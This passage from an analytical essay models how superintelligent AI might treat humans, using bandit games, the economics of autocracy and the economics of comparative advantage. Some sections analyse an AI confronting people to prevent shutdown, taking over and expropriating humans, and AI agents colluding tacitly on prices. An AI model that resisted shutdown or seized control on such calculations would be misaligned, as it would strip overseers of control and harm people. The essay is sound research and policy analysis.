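Let S be the superintelligence's one-time gain from stealing everything, T its yearly gain from skimming, and s its yearly gain after people have fled. Thompson assumes that S is the largest, followed by T and then s, and that buying is worth the least because the superintelligence has to pay. People would most like to be paid, followed by being skimmed, living under the rival, resisting while being skimmed, and finally staying and being robbed of everything.

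People's rule is to flee to a rival after the first full theft and never return. Their threat to leave is credible only if the rival would take less from them than they would lose by staying. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is kinder, or is better at stealing.

With a discount factor of δ, skimming forever is worth T ÷ (1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the superintelligence skims when

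δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, this becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.67. A less patient superintelligence steals everything in the first year, and people then flee to the rival.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, escape and patience all fail at once. This overstates how much escape protects people in his game. An impatient superintelligence robs them before they leave, so escape helps only those who survive the robbery.

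Escape also limits the skim less when moving is costly. If people make 100 a year, the rival takes 30 and moving costs them 10 a year, the local superintelligence can take up to 40 before they leave. If moving means abandoning the mine, and so costs them 50 a year instead of 10, the superintelligence can take up to 80.

### Would rival superintelligences compete?

Thompson acknowledges that the rivals might collude, which would leave people as trapped as if there were only one. He assumes a value for T, so his model does not show that rivals would bid T down.

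Rival superintelligences can sustain an agreement to keep taxes high if they are patient enough. Suppose that n equal rivals can collect 80 a year between them if they all keep taxes high. If one of them cuts its tax slightly, everyone moves there and it collects nearly 80 for a year. The others then retaliate, and taxes fall to almost nothing for good. Keeping the agreement is worth (80/n) ÷ (1 − δ) to each rival, where δ is the discount factor, so none breaks it if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two rivals, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. Patience therefore protects people by stopping a superintelligence from stealing everything, but it also helps a small group of them keep taxes high.

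Experiments with today's AI systems fit this pattern. The pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh described can learn to keep prices high, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the simple trial-and-error programs in earlier studies often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models might not have those weaknesses. In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models acting as sellers colluded without an explicit agreement. One kept its price at $2.00 on the grounds that this matched its competitors' prices. As the researchers added sellers, prices spread out and the models' explanations became more cautious and then defensive.

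The sellers in these experiments were copies of a language model in a simulated market. Superintelligences could be much better at detecting and punishing a rival that stopped cooperating with them, and they could make agreements that people cannot see. The experiments still suggest that people would be safer with twenty superintelligences than with three, if the twenty do not fight.

### The stationary bandit

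In the third game, people can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape it. Thompson finds hope in the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts with China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to put down bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them every year through heavy taxes.

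Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he will not be there to collect it later. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so a bandit who controls a territory and can come back every year earns more by taking only a share. He also benefits from keeping other thieves out and spending money on things that raise output, because he gets part of the increase. Olson calls this stake in the territory's output an encompassing interest.

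If people would produce 100 units without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1 unit, a tax of 50 percent brings in 25 units, the most of any rate. A tax of 75 percent brings in about 19, and a tax of 100 percent brings in nothing. The ruler's share also determines what he will build. A ruler who takes a third of all output will pay for a dam only if it raises output by at least three times its cost.

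The ruler still acts out of self-interest. Olson expects him to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his income, and to spend the surplus on armies, prestige and conquest. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, in contrast to a wolf hunting elk, but ranchers also slaughter their cattle when the meat is worth more than the live animal.

McGuire and Olson (1996) developed the argument mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proving that a self-interested majority in a democracy takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, because its members also earn market income, which high taxes reduce. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that owned shares in human businesses would tax people less than one whose only income was taxes.

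Thompson's third game replaces skimming with a tax. Each year the superintelligence buys, steals or taxes, and people have no moves. Its payoffs rank as before, with S highest, then T, then s, then buying. People cannot flee in this game, but s is still lower than S because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc, and the theft may also have destroyed tools and killed workers. The condition for taxing is again δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, so in the example the superintelligence taxes people if δ is at least 0.67. A less patient superintelligence takes everything now and whatever is left in later years.

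### What the tax has to beat

The result depends heavily on s. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40.

| What the superintelligence gets each year after stealing everything (s) | Smallest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | none |

With s = 50, the condition is 50δ ≥ 60, so δ would have to be at least 1.2. A discount factor is always below 1, so no amount of patience protects people. In general, some δ below 1 satisfies the condition only if T is larger than s. Thompson assumes this when he ranks the payoffs, so his finding that a patient superintelligence spares people follows almost directly from that ranking.

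A superintelligence that has taken the mines could work them with its own machines, and s should then include what the machines dig up. The assumption seems safe only if s is limited to what a robbed and discouraged population can still produce. Otherwise, T exceeds s only if people are worth more to the superintelligence alive and working than their land, metal and energy are without them. Thompson defends this in a footnote that appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people because its own time is better spent on harder problems.

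### How patient would a superintelligence be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient. A digital mind can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

The discount factor depends on how fast the superintelligence can grow its capital, as well as on how long it lives. If it can double its capital every year, a unit of zinc today becomes two units next year, so a unit that arrives next year is worth only half a unit now. Its effective δ is 0.5, even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present. The tax is then worth 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80, and stealing is worth 100 + 10 = 110, so it steals. In this example, it steals whenever its capital can grow by more than 50 percent a year.

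Such growth could not last forever, and the superintelligence would become more patient as growth slowed. The danger is therefore greatest in the early years, when the superintelligence has the most to gain from a head start. It would become patient again sooner if the tax also grew quickly, but that would require people to increase their output almost as fast as the machines did.

War shortens a ruler's horizon too. Olson pointed out that a ruler who doubts he can keep a territory acts more like a roving bandit there, even if he is sure of ruling somewhere. Suppose a superintelligence has a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-in-three chance each year of losing its territory to a rival. Its effective discount factor for that territory is about 0.63, low enough for it to steal.

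The tax base may also disappear because machines become better at the work. A superintelligence can tax for years and steal later. With δ = 0.9, the example superintelligence takes everything as soon as next year's output from its own machines would exceed about 33. If that output starts at 10 and rises by 5 a year, the superintelligence takes everything in the fifth year. An almost perfectly patient one would wait only a year or two longer.

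Human prosperity can itself be dangerous, because it leaves more to steal. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might limit itself, for example by fixing its tax rate or capping its total take, so that people feel safe enough to invest. Suppose this investment raises its tax revenue from 40 to 50 and the amount it could steal at once from 100 to 200. The δ needed to prevent theft then rises from 0.67 to 0.79, so a superintelligence with δ = 0.7 that had left people alone would rob them once they became richer.

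Olson thought that nobody could fully trust an autocrat's promise to respect property, because an autocrat by definition has no court above him to enforce it. An autocrat who looks only one year ahead, he wrote, gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than a year's tax on it. People might foresee such seizures and not invest.

### Rulers who fear prosperity

Many long-lived rulers with a large stake in their countries ruined them anyway. Cowen had doubts about Olson's theory long before the AI debate. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), he suggested that Stalin and Mao may have maximised personal power instead of income, and that a ruler with a lot at stake might resist reform more fiercely because a richer and freer population could overthrow him.

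James Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) models a ruling group that takes a share of national output and decides how much to spend on public works such as roads. Public works raise output, but they also make it easier for the group's opponents to organise and take power. The rulers therefore invest only until their share of the extra output equals the cost of the extra works plus the expected loss from the added risk of being overthrown.

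Suppose a dam costs 10 and adds 40 to output, of which the ruler takes half. Being in power is worth 75 a year more to him than being out of it, and the dam raises the chance of an overthrow by one percentage point. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 counts that added risk as a loss of about 7. He builds the dam because his total loss of 17 is less than the 20 he gains. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 counts the risk as a loss of about 14, which brings his total to 24, so he does not build it. The more patient ruler is worse for his subjects because he places more value on keeping power in the future. Taking a larger share of output can have the same effect, since it makes power more valuable.

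Robinson found that the dictators with the largest stakes governed especially badly. Rafael Trujillo directly controlled about 85 percent of the Dominican economy and owned 60 percent of the land. When he was assassinated in 1961, his fortune was larger than the country's annual output. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy. During their rule, from 1937 to 1979, income per head grew by 0.8 percent a year, the slowest rate in Latin America. Ferdinand Marcos took 50 US cents for every bag of cement sold in the Philippines. Income per head there was 103 percent of South Korea's when he took power in 1965 and 33 percent when he lost it in 1986. Robinson found no sign that the rulers of South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore, whose economies grew fast, had comparable personal holdings.

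A defender of Olson could reply that these dictators expected to lose power at any moment. Robinson considers this and argues that the Somozas and Haiti's Duvaliers were secure for many years. But he chose the cases himself, and a handful of family dictatorships are too few to separate the effect of a large stake from the effects of everything else that was wrong in those countries.

If people could never threaten the superintelligence, Robinson's mechanism would not operate and Olson's would. But people too weak to fight it might still threaten it by building a second superintelligence or helping an existing rival. The first superintelligence might then tolerate farms and mines but forbid computer science, and keep people too poor to buy chips.

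### Payment in advance

In the fourth game, the superintelligence has no long-term stake. It gets one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many superintelligences have a weak claim to it. It therefore has no reason to tax lightly, so Thompson drops taxation. He borrows his solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with African bandits.

People move first, producing either enough zinc to sell or only what they need to survive. The superintelligence then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If they have produced enough to sell, it steals everything. If they have produced only what they need, there is hardly anything to steal, but it can pay now for zinc that they promise to make later. If they break the promise, it takes what little they have.

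The superintelligence ranks stealing a large stock of zinc first, followed by trading (worth E), ignoring people (worth I), and stealing from people who have almost nothing. People prefer trade, then being ignored with a large stock of zinc, then being ignored with little. They would rather be robbed when they have little than when they have a lot, and they foresee that a large stock would be stolen, so they produce little.

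The superintelligence must then choose between paying in advance and leaving. Let β be the discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The superintelligence pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E. If I = 30 and E = 50, β must be at least 0.6. At β = 0.8, paying in advance is worth 40, so the superintelligence does it. At β = 0.5, paying in advance is worth 25, so the superintelligence goes elsewhere and leaves people at subsistence.

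Thompson presents this as the bleakest of his four games, but people get their best outcome, a full price for their zinc, when the superintelligence pays in advance. They do better than in the third game, where they are taxed and Thompson gives them no moves, because here they can refuse to produce.

The refusal works only if the superintelligence cannot force people to mine. Suppose forced labour would produce zinc worth 100 after the same wait. Forced labour is then more profitable than paying in advance if guarding and feeding the workers costs less than 50. Cheap cameras and robot guards would lower that cost.

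People also have to keep their promise to mine the zinc once they have been paid. Thompson says they would, because otherwise the superintelligence would take what they have. But his payoffs leave out the work that people avoid by breaking the promise. If the payment is worth 60 to them and the mining takes effort worth 35 to them, keeping the promise leaves them with 25. Breaking it leaves them with 60 minus whatever the superintelligence can take. The superintelligence will therefore pay in advance only if it can take more than 35 from them. But if it can do that, it could probably punish a refusal to mine just as severely, and then it has no need to pay.

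In the game, the only thing worth taking is zinc that people have already produced. But subsistence farmers still have land, water and ore in the ground. If those are worth more to the superintelligence than the 30 it gets by ignoring people, it will not leave the farmers alone.

### Enslavement and indifference

Thompson also responds to the worry that a superintelligence might enslave people. He argues that enslavement fits his analysis because the superintelligence would be taking labour instead of zinc, and the threat of punishment can deter either kind of theft. A patient slave owner, like a patient tax collector, also has a reason to keep workers healthy enough to work.

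This safety is weak, and it depends on the workers producing more than their upkeep. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, because captives did not produce enough beyond their own food to cover the effort of guarding them, and that slavery became common with more advanced farming. If a captive produces 12 units, eats 10 and takes 3 to guard, keeping him is a net loss. If a superintelligence can guard him for 1, enslaving him is profitable. If he produces only 9, enslaving him is never profitable, and Thompson's games do not settle whether the superintelligence would then free him or kill him.

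The other objection concerns a superintelligence that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their water. Thompson draws on Ronald Coase, who showed in 1960 that people harmed by pollution can pay the polluter to stop, as long as the deal is cheap enough to define and enforce. Thompson adds that the larger the harm, the harder people will try to find a way to pay.

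People may still be unable to pay a superintelligence to stop polluting. Suppose the pollution costs people 1,000, and the superintelligence would lose 300 by stopping. A deal would benefit both sides, but there will be no deal if everything people could offer is worth only 200 to the superintelligence. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore human law could also take the 200 and keep polluting.

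### Should AI systems be short-sighted?

Based on his games, Thompson warns that designing AI to be short-sighted could backfire. If nobody can punish a superintelligence, it refrains from taking everything mainly because it cares about what it would get later.

He is arguing against a view in AI safety research that treats far-sightedness as the danger. Its best-known support comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who studied which choices are best for agents with randomly chosen goals. Shutdown leads nowhere else, so it usually prevents an agent from reaching the outcome it likes best. If shutdown is one of four states an agent could end up in, a randomly chosen goal will favour it only a quarter of the time. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts, Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to gather resources at the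 expense of everyone else. They gave no extended argument for this conjecture, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering everyone.

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models when an AI would confront people to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward r at every step, and people have a fixed chance p of shutting it down at each step. It can end that threat permanently by confronting them. Confrontation always succeeds, but the AI loses C and that step's reward. With a discount factor δ, the AI's expected total is r ÷ (1 − δ(1 − p)) if it never confronts people and δr ÷ (1 − δ) − C if it does so immediately. When δ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, these totals are about 50r and 99r − C, so the AI confronts people unless C is more than about 49r.

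Saklakov also argues that people will try to shut the AI down first if they know it would gain by confronting them, so peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. It would lose if its own goals weighed heavily enough against harming people.

With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, an AI with a discount factor below about 0.91 would not confront people even if it had nothing to lose beyond the lost step. This result is compatible with Thompson's, because Saklakov's model covers whether an AI takes control, while Thompson's third game covers what it does with people after taking control. The table combines the two models, with S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10 as before. It assumes that one step lasts a year and that confrontation brings no loss beyond the lost step.

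| Discount factor | Does it remove people's power to shut it down? | What does it do once in control? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Takes everything |
| 0.8 | No | Taxes people |
| 0.95 | Yes | Taxes people |

In this example, an AI with a discount factor between 0.67 and 0.91 is safe in both respects. This range disappears if the yearly chance of shutdown rises to 25 percent, because even an AI with a discount factor of 0.67 then gains by removing the threat. It also disappears if machines can do people's work well enough that T no longer exceeds s.

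Saklakov's result assumes that the AI does not mind disobeying. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between accepting an order to shut down and evading it. In Saklakov's terms, such an agent has a large C, so it could be patient without being dangerous.

If an AI does not care about people, whether it is better to make it patient or short-sighted depends on whether people can still stop it. While they can, a short-sighted AI has less reason to resist them, and immediate punishment can deter it from stealing even though it is impatient. If people lose that power, a patient AI is the better ruler, as long as their work is worth more to it than their resources would be without them. Designers have to choose while they can still switch the AI off, and a short-sighted design makes it more likely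 that they keep that ability.

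## Whether humans would have anything to sell

Henry Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, which economists often cite as a reason to think people could earn a living alongside machines that do everything better. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to do so than another party would.

Suppose an hour of AI work makes 100 tools or 50 meals, and an hour of human work makes 1 tool or 2 meals. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up 2 tools for each meal it makes, while a person gives up only half a tool, so people have a comparative advantage in meals. Suppose the AI also has a use for meals, perhaps because it sells them to human customers. If meals trade for 1 tool each, a person who cooks for an hour and sells both meals gets 2 tools instead of the 1 she could have made. The AI gets each meal for 1 tool instead of 2. Both sides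 gain at any exchange rate between half a tool and 2 tools per meal.

The price within that range depends on how much AI work there is and who controls it. If many AIs compete for human cooks and still have to make most of their meals themselves, they will bid the price up to 2 tools per meal. The cook then earns 4 tools an hour and gets all the gains from trade. A superintelligence with no competitors could offer barely more than half a tool, which would leave her hardly better off than if she worked alone.

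Even in the better case, the human cook's wage is 4 tools an hour, or 4 percent of the 100 tools an AI makes in that time. An hour of her cooking saves an AI 0.04 hours (144 seconds) of work, in which it could make 4 tools, so no AI would pay her more than that.

### The case that trade protects workers

The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that AI needs computing power, which is always limited, while human brains and muscles use none.

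In Smith's example, an AI doctor's one-hour appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's is worth $200. The compute for the AI's appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the little the doctor can add in another job. Smith also expects a society made rich by AI to pay more for human work. He writes that with an average income of $10 million, rich people would not hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut.

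Séb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, built a website that illustrates the same principle. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a critical blog post, reads the site as claiming that people would keep their jobs alongside a superintelligence. A commenter objected that Krier was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is closer to human ability, and the blogger replied that the site also has a section on superintelligence. The argument is stronger for AGI, because people may still do some tasks better than it can.

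Smith stresses in the 2026 repost that he described good jobs for nearly everyone as a possibility, not a certainty. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and earn a fraction of today's wages.

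### If AI workers can be copied

A human expert can't see a patient and do engineering in the same hour, but an AI can do both if someone starts another copy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that using an AI for one task therefore costs only as much as running one more copy. He thinks comparative advantage could remain literally true while the price of human labour fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

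Suppose an hour of AI work sells for $100 because AI is scarce. A tool then costs $1 and a meal $2, so a human cook who makes two meals an hour earns $4. If companies make so many copies of the AI that an hour of its work sells for $1, the cook earns 4 cents an hour. But a tool now costs 1 cent and a meal 2 cents, so her hourly wage still buys 4 tools or 2 meals. She can afford less only of things that extra AI workers cannot make cheaper. If a room still rents for $10 a night, she has to work 250 hours instead of 2.5 to pay for it.

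Smith says that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and finds more uses for it, which pushes its price back up. This is his reply to people who say that compute will become too cheap for his argument to work. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes a race in which companies rush to produce more AI labour when it is expensive, and entrepreneurs (including AI ones) rush to find new uses for it when it is cheap. The price depends on which side moves faster.

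Demand can keep the price of an hour of AI work above the cost of supplying another hour only while something stops companies from supplying more. Smith points to the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Rising factory costs might limit supply for a long time, but a superintelligence good at engineering would be well placed to find a cheaper way to make chips.

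### If dealing with people takes effort

In the example, the AI saves 144 seconds by buying two meals. The cook needs at least 1 tool in return, since she could have made one in the same hour, and a tool takes the AI 36 seconds to make. That leaves a gain of 108 seconds for the two sides to share. If the AI needs more than 108 seconds to explain the order, check the food and collect it, no price benefits both sides.

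The gain from human work shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times better at both tasks, people keep the same comparative advantage, but the gain from an hour of their work falls to about 11 seconds of AI time. Kulveit notes that five-year-olds are not employable in a modern economy, though the theorem of comparative advantage applies to them too. He expects people to struggle with how fast machines work and with machines that exchange information in forms no human can read.

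Critics often compare trade between people and a superintelligence to trade between people and ants. A commenter on the post about Krier disagrees that the difference in power is what rules out such trade. The commenter argues that people would happily give mosquitoes stored animal blood in return for an end to biting, since this would be cheaper than exterminating them. Mosquitoes cannot make such an agreement, but humans can. However, the comparison leaves out what it takes to keep the weaker party alive. Another commenter replies that a superintelligence would have to spend resources on killing people only once and could use their land and energy from then on.

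### If machines can use the land

Suppose a cook earns 40 tools a day and rents the plot she lives on. If the landlord covered the plot with solar panels, it could power an extra hour of AI work a day, worth 100 tools, of which 30 would go on equipment. The plot could therefore bring in up to 70 tools a day in rent as a solar site, but at most 40 from her. She would lose her home even though she works as well as ever and AIs would still buy her meals. If she owned the plot, she could stay or lease it out for more than she earns.

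Smith's most frightening limit to his argument is that people and AI may compete for the same resources. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human labor needed to keep them had more profitable uses, so owners sent them to the glue factory. Smith accepts that AI's owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. In his argument, a shortage of compute protects workers only if energy and land are not the main things needed to make more of it.

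He expects governments to prevent mass starvation by taxing AI's owners or limiting its use of resources, and in 2026 he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. This relies on people still controlling governments.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will not be displaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise and trade. It concedes that this is a plausible reading of history, not a mathematical proof. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. No economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want one, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on.

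*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's theory of trade compares trading with being left alone, and horses never had the option of being left alone. A dictator who conquered a neighbouring country would still assign work according to comparative advantage, because that produces the most, but the conquered people would get whatever he chose to give them.

Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person sells a video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. If the AI would lose only the gains from trade when an attempt to take the energy fails, it should try whenever its chance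 of success is above one in a thousand. Armstrong says one in fifty thousand, which seems to ignore the gains from trade. He concludes that trade adds no protection for people who are not already protected from expropriation.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is responding to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

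To earn the sunlight, people would have to make more with it than the superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd. He notes that the textbook arithmetic of trade assumes both sides' workers survive whatever happens. His argument depends on the superintelligence not caring about people at all. Even slight concern might save them, since he calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive.

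### Hanson: wages rise, then fall

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled what happens to wages as computers get cheaper. Output in his simplest model is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Ordinary computers make workers more productive. Intelligent machines count as labour, so L is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers.

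At first, a machine that can replace a worker is so expensive that nobody builds one. Human wages rise as the economy grows, and investors start building machine workers once the wage covers a machine's yearly cost. That cost is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which its price is falling. The falling price counts because an investor who waits can buy the machine for less. If the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, a $100,000 machine has to earn about $40,000 a year.

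Once machine workers cost less than human ones, investors build them until the wage has fallen to match. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, as long as the interest rate stays constant. A $40,000 salary would shrink to $1,250 in ten years. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what people need to survive if machines need less. He finds that wages follow a similar rise and fall when machines take over one type of job at a time.

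With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, Hanson finds that growth in the economy as a whole rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who kept a constant share of all capital would become very rich. A capital income of $1,000 a year would grow to about $90,000 over the decade in which the $40,000 salary fell to $1,250.

Wages can also recover if people insist that humans perform some services, perhaps for status. Hanson finds that if such work keeps a 5 percent share of output, wages rise with output even after machines take over all other work, although output then takes 27 months to double.

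### Restrepo: wages stop growing

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a less bleak result for wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that society develops AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, grows too or its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

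Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose only humans cooked. As compute grew, AIs would make more and more tools while the number of meals stayed the same. At some point, the owners of compute would gain by using some of it to cook. Comparative advantage doesn't require people to specialise in some tasks and AI in others. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's own theory, when one side is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price.

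In the example, AIs would then make both tools and meals, and a meal would be worth 2 tools. A person saves an AI 0.01 hours by making tools for an hour and 0.04 hours by cooking, so she cooks. Restrepo calls the larger figure her compute-equivalent. If AI can do all the work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + the compute-equivalents of all workers),

where Q is the amount of compute and A is the output from one unit of it. A worker earns A multiplied by her compute-equivalent. The table counts compute in hours of AI work, values a meal at 2 tools, and assumes that people work 100 hours in total.

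| Hours of AI work | Total output, in tools | Human wage per hour, in tools | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 4 | 50% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 4 | 4% |
| 9,996 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.04% |

In Restrepo's model, the wage stays constant, while nearly all the gains from growth go to the owners of compute. Output grows as fast as compute, and an extra unit of compute remains as useful as ever. Wages fall in Hanson's model because he assumes diminishing returns. Machine workers multiply faster than output, so each worker, human or machine, produces less and less.

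Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower estimate, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. If replacing a worker took as much compute as her brain uses, compute would have to double about 16 times before workers' share of income fell to half. More efficient AI would bring that point closer. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations per second, at which workers' share would be practically zero.

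The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a job. Workers whose skills machines cannot yet copy may earn a large premium until AI can do all of their tasks.

Human-only jobs support wages in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's. Hanson assumes that some customers will accept only a human. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, and he asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones were available. If he is right, companies leave a job to people only because its wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

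### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no compute. If some workers left the AI economy and produced things the old way, they would make as much as they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much by staying.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose that before AGI a worker made goods worth $100 a day on land that rented for $10. If machines bid the rent up to $120, she can no longer live the old way unless she owns the land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails for wages alone if land or energy is scarce, because the workers who left would have to compete for it. He replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But people do not own land equally,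 and some own none.

The economists Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) raise further objections in *Discussion*, a published commentary on the paper. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Workers today already benefit from computers, so they could lose in the move from partial to full automation even if the theorem is correct. The economists also cite evidence that wages have usually fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

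They also question whether output can keep growing in proportion to compute when the economy needs materials such as rare earths. This matters for wages too, because the wage in Restrepo's model stays constant only if extra compute never becomes less useful. Some work may also be valuable because a human does it. People watch athletes for the human struggle, for example, and it isn't obvious that any amount of compute could replace that. This helps only workers whose customers care who does the job.

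All this may take a long time. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study covers only one technology, and it addresses how fast automation happens, not where wages end up. Thompson and colleagues' last objection is political. The owners of AI companies could become so powerful that they no longer have to pay workers what their work is worth.

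### Living on capital

If wages stagnate or collapse, people can still live well on income from what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider who would own the capital. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Thomas Piketty was wrong that, in the past, inequality tended to grow without strong redistribution. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality, because more robots would be useful even without more workers to operate them. The share of income that goes to capital, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would approach 100 percent.

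Small differences in saving would then grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 70 percent, so their wealth grows by 18 and 14 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family is almost six times as rich as the second, and after a century it is about 31 times as rich. The second family is still getting richer, and Trammell and Patel, whose concern is inequality, accept that even wages might be very high in absolute terms.

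Many people would start with almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much value in an automated economy.

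Poor countries would have the same problem. They have grown quickly by importing equipment and know-how that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper in which Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that this stops working once capital can replace labour. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital per person it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5 percent of the world's income today. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise towards 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet, which would make land the most important asset.

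Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. Capital already moves between countries more easily than people do, and fast growth would make it more mobile. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about ten years at a 5 percent return, but after only one year at a 100 percent return.

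### Whether people would keep what they own

Kulveit criticizes most economic writing about AGI, such as *Capital in the 22nd Century*, for taking property rights as given. Property is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and its owner keeps it only if the state is able and willing to enforce the claim. The workers' wages in Restrepo's model and the families' dividends in Trammell and Patel's depend on institutions that the models assume but do not explain.

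He also asks who would own the capital. Hanson's model already allows for machine workers that borrow the cost of their own construction and repay it from their wages. They could then keep what they earn. AIs could save, invest and consume like anyone else if governments allowed them to own property.

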